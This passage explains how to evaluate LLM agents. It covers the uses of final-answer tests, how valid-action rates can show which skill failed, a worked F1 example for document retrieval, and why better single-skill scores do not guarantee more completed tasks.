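Short tests remain useful alongside such a suite. Yehudai and colleagues note that checking only a final answer is fast, cheap and easy to automate, so it suits frequent checks for whether an update has broken something. Short tests can also include enough questions to detect small gains. With 10,000 questions, and one answer in 20 changing between versions, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points is detectable. A fixed answer key also gives the same answer the same grade every time, while an LLM judge with a rubric may not.

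Accuracy scores can also help identify which skill failed. Ma and colleagues measured the share of an agent's actions that were valid commands. It was 59% for Text-Davinci-003 and 76% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, yet Text-Davinci-003 had a slightly higher progress rate, 37% to 34%. Its weakness was apparently in writing commands, not planning, so a developer would know what to work on. The success rates alone, 16% and 14%, would not reveal this.

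F1 suits steps where partial overlap has a clear meaning, such as finding the right documents. If an agent needs four documents and retrieves five, three of them correct, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 67%. A developer can then see that it missed one document and fetched two it didn't need.

Better scores on single skills don't guarantee more finished work. In *AgentGym2*, agents that found suitable online tools more often also completed more tasks. But many attempts still failed after the agent had found the right tool, because it also had to call the tool correctly and combine it with others.
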